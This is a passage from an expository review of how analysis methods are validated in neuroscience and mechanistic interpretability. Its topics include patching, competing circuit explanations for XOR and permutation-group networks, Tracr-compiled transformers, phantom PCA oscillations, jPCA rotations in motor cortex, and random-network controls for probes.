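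Linear regression predicted one network's activity from another's only moderately well. The inputs to the networks' units were almost linearly related, but the curve that converts each unit's total input into its output made the outputs less so. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the curve, applied a linear mapping and then reapplied the curve. This method predicted activity better and was better at telling layers apart. The extra flexibility helped because it matched how the networks work. A much more flexible mapping predicted about as well but blurred the differences between layers.

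An approximate version also improved predictions between mice. On human brain scans it did no better than ordinary regression, perhaps because each measurement combines too many neurons. Thobani and colleagues also recommend predicting in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model. Like Versteeg and colleagues' simplicity score, this can reveal features that a model has and the brain lacks. Predicting the models from human brain scans distinguished some models that had predicted the scans equally well.

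These results show that making a mapping stricter is not always an improvement. They don't refute Avitan and Golan, because Thobani and colleagues showed that a better mapping can distinguish the layers of one kind of network, which is a different task from identifying one network among 20 from noisy choices.

The best measure also depends on what a researcher wants to distinguish. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision networks from six families. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average similarity within them, then dividing by the typical spread.

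| Measure | Separation of families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 |

Soft matching, which pairs individual units as closely as possible, did much better than regression here. But in Thobani and colleagues' mouse and human data, it separated brain areas less well than regression because it often failed to recognise the same area in two individuals. Wu and colleagues also assume that networks from the same family should look alike, although networks from different families may learn similar solutions. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that combining several measures recovered known groupings better than any single one.

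### Images on which the models disagree

Defenders of similarity scores can reply that the scores still help rule out bad models. Han and colleagues call ranking a first step in testing a model, and a model that can't predict a brain's strongest signals is probably missing something important. But as the example of the rotated neurons shows, a low score may only mean that the model represents the same information differently.

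Researchers can also choose better images. If an experimenter tests the two-unit network only on inputs with the same value of the easy feature, all the variation in the full network comes from the hard feature, and the easy-only network can't predict any of it. The experimenter can choose useful inputs without knowing what the hard feature is, by looking for ones on which two candidate models' predictions differ.

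*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports simulations in which each candidate model took a turn generating the data. Images chosen to make the models disagree identified the model that had generated the data more often than randomly chosen images did, for all three families of images in the study. To determine whether a network combines information only locally or across the whole image, Han and colleagues suggest a similar test, which checks whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing.

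Another improvement is to report more than one number. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses repeated measurements to find the reproducible dimensions of a brain's responses, and tests which of them a model recovers. In the two-unit example, this would show that the easy-only network recovers one dimension and misses the other.

Choosing images on which models disagree works only if the candidates differ in the relevant way. If none of them computes the hard feature, they may all agree on inputs where the brain computes something different. Avitan and Golan point out that the true model of the brain is never among the candidates, so even a method that always identified the right network in simulations could pick a poor model of the brain. Han and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists may have to test a model's architecture separately, by examining the brain's circuits directly.

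## Explaining very small neural networks

Similarity scores compare patterns of activity, but they don't show how a network reaches its answers. For a network with only a few neurons, mechanistic interpretability researchers can list every possible explanation of a given kind and check whether only one passes the usual tests.

### Patching and circuits

Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. In the adding machine, the carry wire is on for 47 plus 38 and off for 41 plus 38. Copying the wire's state from the first run into the second makes the machine display 89 instead of 79. Cutting the wire, as in a lesion study, would not have changed the result for 41 plus 38, so patching reveals more in this case.

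A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers say carries out some behaviour. They often look for one by patching, which means copying the values of one part at a time from one run of the network into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the result can depend on the direction of copying. "Noising" copies values from a run with an altered input into a normal run, and "denoising" does the reverse. Suppose the output needs both unit A and unit B. Noising finds both, because spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising finds neither, because restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either unit is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

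### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried the two main strategies for explaining a network.

The first strategy starts with a circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subset of the network as if it were a complete network and kept those that made no errors. In each circuit, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activity above it as 1 and below it as 0. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

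The second strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. A match is tested with a form of patching, in which copying activity in those neurons must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm, for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways of matching them to it that passed perfectly.

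Two explanations of a single circuit, from another network with the same design, show how they can conflict. The circuit's second hidden layer has two neurons, here called P and Q, that feed the output. The boundaries listed by Méloux and colleagues imply this order of activity:

| Inputs | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Medium | Medium |
| One 0, one 1 | Low | High |
| Both 1 | High | Low |

If medium activity counts as 1, P signals that the inputs are equal, and the output is the opposite of P. Q signals that the inputs are not both 1, and the output doesn't depend on it. If medium activity counts as 0, P signals that both inputs are 1, and the output doesn't depend on P. Q signals that the inputs differ, and the output matches Q. Both explanations fit the activity perfectly, but P determines the output in the first and Q determines it in the second.

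A patching experiment could rule out at least one of them. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and the researcher replaces P's activity with its high activity from a run where both inputs are 1. The first explanation predicts that the output will change to 0, and the second predicts that it will stay at 1. The first strategy doesn't include this experiment because it checks an interpretation only against activity that occurs on ordinary inputs.

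Patching doesn't always settle the matter either. In the same network, the algorithm "at least one input is 1, and not both" passed every patching test with its first part placed in either of two neurons. A simplified network shows how this can happen. Units R and S each output 1 if at least one input is 1, unit T outputs the number of inputs that are 1, and the network answers 1 if

R + S − T > 0

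The total is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Copying R's value from a run where both inputs are 0 into a run where one input is 1 changes the total from 1 to 0, as if "at least one input is 1" had become false. Copying S has the same effect, and both units also pass this test for every other pair of inputs. A researcher could report that R holds the value of "at least one input is 1", or that S does, and support either claim with a perfect score.

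The large counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because some of the explanations differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. But the two accounts of P and Q predict different results from the same intervention, so the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to modify the network.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

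Researchers cannot enumerate every circuit in a large network, but they have found evidence that several circuits can explain the same behaviour there too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost exactly. The proof relies on there being so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same result.

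Researchers can also get different circuits from the same model because their estimates are noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits changed substantially when researchers drew new data or altered the experimental design. More data could reduce some of that variation, but it would not help researchers choose between R and S.

### Two explanations of the same multiplication

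In the XOR study, the researchers searched for rival explanations. In another case, two groups studied the same kind of network and came to believe different explanations.

The networks learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and doing one after another gives another permutation, called their product. A set with such a multiplication rule is called a group, and this one is known as S₅. The network receives two permutations and must output their product. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same setup, trains on a random 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs and tests on the other 8,640. A network can get the test pairs right only by learning something about the rule. It typically memorises the training pairs first and gets the test pairs right much later, a pattern called grokking.

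In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. The idea is easier to follow with three cards, which have only six permutations. If the three positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle, swapping two cards corresponds to reflecting the triangle, and moving all three corresponds to rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees. Each reflection or rotation corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix.

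1. Convert both permutations into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix of the product.
3. For each of the six possible answers, multiply by the matrix that undoes it, and add up the two numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum is called the trace.

For example, swapping the cards in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Each swap corresponds to a reflection of the triangle, and the two reflections together make a rotation by 120 degrees. Undoing the correct answer returns the triangle to where it started, so the trace is 2, the highest possible value.

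In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup but concluded that the network tracks where individual objects go. With three cards, one unit might check whether the card from position 1 ends up in position 3. Positions 1, 2 and 3 could have the values 2, 0 and −2. The unit would then take the value of the position where the first permutation sends the card and subtract the value of the position from which the second permutation moves a card to position 3.

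In the example, the first swap moves the card to position 2, and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 3. The total is 0 − 0 = 0, which means the card ends up in position 3. A nonzero total rules this out. A unit of this kind passes on only positive totals, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect negative ones. The permutations that send a given card to a given position form a coset, which gives the explanation its name. After the units have ruled out every wrong placement, only the correct permutation remains.

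The two algorithms produce closely related scores:

| Possible answer | Trace | Cards in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| The correct permutation | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the three swaps | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other two | −1 | 3 |

The trace always equals 2 minus the number of misplaced cards, so a network that counts misplaced cards can produce the same outputs as one that multiplies matrices. This weakens part of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence, the finding that two patterns predicted by their algorithm explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs of a network trained on S₅.

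They could also recover the matrices of the product almost exactly from the hidden units' activity, and removing the main set of these matrices destroyed the network's performance. But this doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. The positions of the cards together determine the matrix, so a researcher could compute it even from activity that represented only those positions.

Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on permutations of six objects. Over 99 per cent of the hidden units showed the coset pattern to some degree, usually very strongly. They then replaced the units' usual response, which discards negative totals, with one that makes them positive. Although the networks had never trained with this response, their average error score fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset explanation predicts an improvement, because a negative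 total is as useful as a positive one for ruling out a placement.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described real features of the units but had not fully explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the hidden units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' explanation allowed many choices of values for the positions, including some that would make the network fail.

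The triangle shows how the two accounts fit together. Along a line parallel to one side, its corners can lie at 2, 0 and −2, the values that the coset unit uses. The matrices move the corners, and the unit's value is the position where one corner lands on the line. This value is the same for every permutation that sends a given card to the same corner, so the unit also shows the coset pattern. For S₅, Wu and colleagues found five evenly spaced points in four dimensions instead of three corners. They also found that a complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of points.

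To compare the explanations, they turned them into guarantees of accuracy. The simplest way to learn a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a certain accuracy with less computation:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its correct answer beats the next best.
3. Calculate how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones.
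4. Count an input as certainly correct if the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the margin is 5 and the outputs could shift the comparison by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could shift it by 8, we can't tell from these numbers whether the network is right.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
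| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

These figures come from 100 networks trained on S₅. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half, giving the average of 50.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks actually departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking units for some pairs of points.

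A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the calculation would fail if the network differed much from the idealised version. A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because it may result from how the explanation was turned into a calculation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions they made in doing this for the coset explanation may have been too pessimistic.

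Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results pointed in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, their results did little to confirm it.

The new explanation also resolved a puzzle from the first study, which was why networks trained on S₅ learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The set learned more often needs only five points, and therefore 25 units, while the other needs ten points and 100 units.

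*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved that training a simplified version of this network almost surely leads each unit to specialise in one irreducible set of matrices (a set that doesn't split into smaller ones). The proof applies to units that square their input and to training on every pair. It explains why the matrix patterns appear, but doesn't settle the original dispute because the coset pattern is compatible with them.

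### Networks compiled from a program

Researchers can avoid such disputes by writing the algorithm first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers work on each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer.

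One program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to that position. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each variable can take. It turns the marking step into a layer that works on each position separately, and the averaging step into an attention layer that gives equal weight to every letter so far. It then puts the layers in order, gives each variable its own space in the list of numbers at each position, and writes out the weights. The finished network uses 14 numbers per position, including one for the mark and one for the running fraction.

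A researcher can therefore compare a method's result with the program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated many programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained another network to recover each program from the transformer's weights. This network reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its answers were functionally equivalent to the original. The two figures differ because different programs can do the same job, which is another identifiability problem.

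Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this success to the simple form of compiled weights, in which each variable has its own space and most weights are zero. Trained networks often pack many features into the same numbers, so a method that works on compiled weights may fail on trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to use fewer numbers per position. The letter-counting network still worked with six numbers instead of 14. But a compressed network that sorted numbers almost perfectly no longer followed its program exactly. The compiled version stored each item's destination by switching on one of several numbers, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single number. The compressed network's layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. Compression therefore made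 the network more realistic but the ground truth less reliable. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

Translating an ordinary trained transformer into a program is much harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that an equivalent program exists for some transformers, provided that one of their operations behaves linearly. But the guaranteed program grows exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers have to simplify it and check that it still behaves like the network.

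### Patching a direction the network doesn't use

Large networks often spread a feature over many units, so researchers may patch a direction (a weighted combination of units) in the activity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching can identify a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a network distinguishes singular nouns (−1) from plural ones (+1) with three units. Unit 1 follows the feature but affects nothing. Unit 2 is always 0 on ordinary inputs, though it would affect the output if it became active. Unit 3 carries the information, and

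output = unit 3 + 2 × unit 2

Copying unit 1 from a plural run into a singular run doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on unit 1. Copying unit 2 doesn't change it either, because unit 2 is 0 in both runs. But patching the sum of the two units while keeping their difference fixed does change the output. In the singular run, units 1 and 2 are −1 and 0, so their sum and difference are both −1. In the plural run, their sum is 1. For the sum to be 1 and the difference −1, the units must be 0 and 1, so unit 2 becomes active and the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1.

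The patch turns a singular into a plural by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the network stores the feature in this direction, but could discover the error by patching the units separately, or by noticing that unit 2 has taken a value it never normally has.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the formal definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that such an explanation can still help predict and control a network. The direction in the example could be used to change the output, but it would not show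 how the network normally recognises a plural.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers who test an algorithm by patching also have to choose a mapping, a rule that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. Most use linear mappings, but the theory behind these tests, called causal abstraction, doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping.

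A network that computes XOR shows the basic problem. Suppose one of its layers has a different pattern of activity for each of the four possible inputs. A researcher who believes that the network first computes whether both inputs are 1 can label one pattern "yes" and the other three "no". The labels will always be correct, however the network uses the patterns, because the mapping from patterns to labels itself computes whether both inputs are 1. An unrestricted mapping can also pass patching tests, because it can select a pattern that makes the network produce whatever output the researcher's algorithm requires.

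Requiring linear mappings prevents much of this but could exclude correct explanations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly non-linear way. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. This partly supports using linear mappings on language models, though researchers who search mainly for linear representations are less likely to find non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without an assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

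### Automated investigators

Language models can now do some of this work. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose analysis tools, run experiments on a network and revise their hypotheses. Some agents study only the network's behaviour. Tools for examining a network's internals seem to add little so far. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, gave the agents no clear advantage.

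It is also hard to tell whether an agent's explanation is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that agents give open-ended answers that can vary a lot between runs, and that the networks they study often have no clear ground truth. Evaluators can compare an agent's answer with a human explanation, but the paper found that apparent agreement can hide deeper problems. The human explanation may also be wrong or incomplete. In early 2023, for instance, an evaluator who relied on Chughtai and colleagues' account of the permutation networks would have marked an agent wrong for reporting cosets.

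## How to validate a method on simulated data before using it

The tests described so far suggest a procedure for trying out a method on artificial data before using it on a brain or a large language model:

1. State the claim that the method is meant to support.
2. Build some data in which the claim is true and some in which it is false.
3. Give both the noise, smoothness and missing units of real recordings.
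4. Count how often the method supports the claim when it is false, and how often it misses the claim when it is true.
5. Only then analyse the real recordings.

Researchers often do only half of the second step. They show that their method finds a pattern they put into simulated data, but never check whether it also finds that pattern in data that doesn't contain it.

### Waves in data that contain none

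In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that principal component analysis can return wave-shaped components from data that contain no oscillation. A neuroscientist who finds such components in recordings could wrongly conclude that the neurons have a rhythm. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that this happens with signals that change smoothly over time or space, and with brief signals that occur at different times in different recordings. Both are common in neuroscience.

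Six short recordings are enough to show the effect. Each covers six moments and contains one burst of activity that lasts two moments. The burst starts one moment later in each successive recording, and in the last one it wraps around from moment 6 to moment 1.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second recording | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
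| One component | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another component | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The two components are a cosine wave and a sine wave that together account for 75 per cent of the variance, although none of the recordings contains a repeating pattern.

The waves arise because principal component analysis uses only the covariances between time points. Here the covariance of two time points depends only on how far apart they are, so shifting every recording by one time step leaves the covariances unchanged. The components must therefore fit the shifted data equally well. Sine and cosine waves meet this requirement because shifting either one produces a mixture of the sine and cosine with the same frequency.

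Konstantin (2012) gives a larger example in a blog post, with 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a random 250-value signal. The components are again sine and cosine waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same connection for physical systems on grids of any dimension.

Smooth signals produce waves for a similar reason, because their values are similar only at nearby moments. Even a random walk, which adds a random step at each moment, produces smooth waves if it is long and has many dimensions. The first component then accounts for about 61 per cent of the variance, which could easily be mistaken for an important discovery.

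Interpretability researchers can run into this when they plot how a transformer's activity changes from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to a running total. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the activity follows a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

Recordings of a real rhythm that starts at random times would also produce sine and cosine components, so the neuroscientist can't distinguish the two cases by the shape of the components. A better way to support the claim that neurons have a rhythm is to check whether the activity repeats within single recordings.

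### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates during reaching movements, much as a sine wave plotted against a cosine wave traces a circle. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed some of the data, covering 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach.

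Churchland's group first reduced the recordings to six principal components. They then used a method called jPCA, which looks for planes in which the activity follows a rule of this form:

d*x*/d*t* = −*ωy*

d*y*/d*t* = *ωx*

A point that obeys these equations circles the origin at a steady speed set by *ω*. The group took the rotations as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the population's present state determines its next one. The rival view is that the neurons represent features of the movement, such as its direction.

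Rotations can also appear when neurons fire one after another. Suppose neuron A has a burst of activity and neuron B has one slightly later. On a graph with A's activity on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the point representing their current activity moves right, then up and to the left as B takes over, and finally back down. The point traces a loop even though neither neuron affects the other.

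Lebedev and colleagues tested jPCA, a method that looks for rotations in neural activity, on 218 simulated neurons. Each neuron fired a single burst, one millisecond after the neuron before it, and the size of the burst varied at random between conditions. The neurons had no tuning to movement and no connections, but jPCA still found rotations. When all the neurons fired at the same time, it found none. In the real recordings, neurons also peaked in a fairly consistent order across different reaches.

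The simulations also showed the opposite error, in which jPCA misses rotations that are present. By default, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average response across all conditions. When the sequence started at the same time in every condition, this subtraction removed most of it, and jPCA returned only noise. The rotations appeared when Lebedev and colleagues started the sequence at different times in different conditions or left out the subtraction. The default method failed even on a very clear rotation, in which half the neurons followed a sine wave and the other half a cosine wave.

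These results make rotations weak evidence for a dynamical system, but they don't show that motor cortex isn't one. The circuit's own dynamics could be what makes the neurons fire in order, as in a feedforward chain.

### Controls that resemble the recordings

If the artificial data are much simpler than the real recordings, nearly any recording will look unusual by comparison. Some researchers test for a rhythm by shuffling measurements in time, which destroys the smoothness of the signal as well as any rhythm. A signal in which each measurement is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise drifts but has no rhythm. At the lowest frequencies, its power is about 19 times the average for shuffled copies, so comparing it with them could easily suggest a slow rhythm.

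Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published a more demanding test in 2017. It generates surrogate data that match the real recordings in their averages and in their correlations across time, neurons and conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible. The researcher then runs the same analysis on the real data and on many surrogate datasets. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied the test to recordings from people with paralysis. It explains that a pattern counts as surprising only if it is stronger in the real data than these averages and correlations would predict.

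*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared neural recordings with 1,000 surrogate datasets and found that the rotations were significant, so smoothness and simple correlations are not enough to explain them. However, the surrogates don't preserve which neurons are active at which moments, so they may also lose the kind of sequence that Lebedev and colleagues simulated. A significant result therefore doesn't clearly distinguish a sequence of bursts from a dynamical system.

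In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated the rival explanation, using neurons tuned to hand velocity with different delays, and got rotations. They then reassigned each neuron's data to different kinds of reach, while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. The simulated neurons' rotations did not depend on the original assignment, and the test supported a dynamical system as the explanation for the real recordings. Lebedev and colleagues object that some reassignments may have made the data unsuitable for jPCA, so that the method missed rotations that were still there.

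Evidence that doesn't rely on jPCA makes the case for dynamics better than the rotations alone would suggest. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* measured whether recordings are simpler when described by patterns across neurons or by patterns across conditions. Recordings from primary visual cortex were simpler across neurons, as idealised models predict for responses that reflect outside variables. Recordings from primary motor cortex were simpler across conditions, as the models predict for activity that the population's own dynamics produce. Among existing models of motor cortex, only dynamical ones matched the recordings.

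A realistic test should also leave out data that a real experiment would miss. When the feedback-controller study reduced the number of neurons to match its smaller sets of muscle and movement signals, the neural rotations were no longer significant. A researcher who had recorded only those few neurons might have concluded that there were no rotations. The study therefore drew 1,000 random samples of neurons, each the same size as the set of muscle or movement signals, and compared the strength of the rotations instead of their significance.

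You can also make a test realistic by adding an invented answer to real data, as Mah and colleagues did when they assigned artificial deficits to images of real stroke damage. A simulation should also include mistakes that people make in practice, such as drawing brain regions in the wrong places, which harmed the results most in the Oxford simulations of brain scans.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis common at the time found areas of the salmon's brain where the signal appeared related to the task. Schilling, Sedley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception*, mention the scan together with the 6502 study as a way to check standard methods on a known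 system. The scan contained real scanner noise, but because the salmon was dead, any apparent response to the task had to be a false positive.

The mistake was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. Suppose a scan divides a brain into 60,000 voxels that contain only noise, and a researcher tests each one with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. About 60 voxels will pass by accident. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm, usually 5 per cent, by the number of tests. Each voxel then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

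The correction also makes the method miss more real activity. A truly active voxel whose signal is, on average, four times as large as its typical random error would pass the uncorrected test 82 per cent of the time, but the corrected test only 21 per cent of the time. A dead salmon has no real activity to miss, so the researcher also needs scans with real or simulated signals of known strength to measure these misses.

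### Networks that have learned nothing

A neural network with random weights is a natural control for interpretability methods, because it has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which methods gave plausible explanations of such networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to affect the output, can still look convincing when the weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations for small random networks.

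The paper also reports new experiments with probes, which are simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. Researchers usually compare a probe with guessing. Here the researchers also trained probes on 100 random versions of the network and calculated

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random versions)

If none of the 100 random versions matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 versions, *p* can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

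| Information | Trained network | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Final layers significantly better |

BERT and Pythia-160m are fairly small language models. In the first experiment, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. Without the random versions, a researcher could easily have concluded from this that BERT had learned to represent whether a review was positive.

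Random networks do contain some structure, so it may seem unfair to call these results false alarms. Suppose a network represents "good" by 1 and "bad" by −1, and a layer with a random weight multiplies both by −0.7. The layer has learned nothing, but it preserves the information, so a probe only has to learn that negative numbers now mean "good".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point. The probes correctly show that the information is available, but they don't show that the trained layers computed it. A researcher can measure what the trained layers added by subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's. In the experiment on places, the random versions kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. A probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings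 alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, so they contributed something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A random network can also be too strict a control. If a trained network copies useful information from its input and relies on that information, a probe may do no better on the trained network than on a random one. The review experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so it may have missed a modest advantage. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment.

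The choice of control depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling the correct answers shows how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn. Randomising one block of layers helps test whether that block matters. Randomly rotating all the activity keeps the information available to a linear probe but mixes the units, so it is useful for testing claims about individual units.

None of these controls can distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. That requires an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, such as the patching test for the two accounts of the XOR circuit.

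### Simulations that favour the method

Researchers can make a test too easy by simulating data with the same model they use for the analysis. Suppose a method assumes that each neuron's response follows a cosine curve that peaks at one direction. If every simulated neuron behaves this way, the method will recover the preferred directions very well. But a real neuron might respond equally strongly to two opposite directions. The best-fitting cosine with a single peak is then a flat line, so the method would report that the neuron has no preferred direction.

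Dyer and Kording illustrate the same danger with three sets of points that have identical principal components. The first is a single bell-shaped cloud, for which principal component analysis is ideal. The second is several overlapping clouds, and the third is the outline of a dinosaur. A researcher who simulated only single clouds would never discover that the method gives the same components for the dinosaur.

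Data simulated from the analysis model are still useful for checking that the software works. After that, the simulated data should come from models that break the analysis model's assumptions, for instance by adding hidden units, curved relationships or slow drifts. More flexible methods need such tests too. Dyer and Kording point out that these methods can pick up accidental details of the data, and give the false rotations from jPCA as an example.

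Repeated tuning can also fit a method too closely to its test system, as Sutera and colleagues suspected of their winning entry in the connectomics challenge. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a method on 100 simulated cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 79 per cent on average, by luck. New cases would give a fair estimate of its accuracy, preferably cases from a simulator that nobody used during development.

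### Testing a method when nobody knows the answer

Lindsay proposes testing methods on trained networks whose algorithms are unknown, and judging the methods by new experiments. This addresses the worries that knowing the answer can guide the analyst and that test systems with tidy mechanisms favour methods that find tidy mechanisms.

Her plan would produce a table of methods and networks, showing where each method works and which methods suit each kind of network. The networks don't have to work like brains, because a useful method should reveal something about two systems that solve a task differently, whether they are two animals or an animal and a network. An investigator who has recorded every unit in a network also can't blame a puzzling result on an unrecorded area.

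A simpler remedy for Lindsay's first worry is to have one person build the test system and hide the answer from the analyst, as the LIGO team did with its fake signal. This doesn't address the second worry, because the builder may still choose a tidy mechanism. Trained networks are more likely to contain something nobody expected.

However, an analysis can make correct predictions and still miss much of what a system computes. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on an easy and a hard question, and the feature for the easy question dominated the network's activity. An analyst could find that feature, predict that changing it would flip the answer to the easy question, and confirm the prediction. This analysis would earn the highest grade on Lindsay's scale, although it had missed half of what the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues could recognise such a failure because they had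 chosen both questions.

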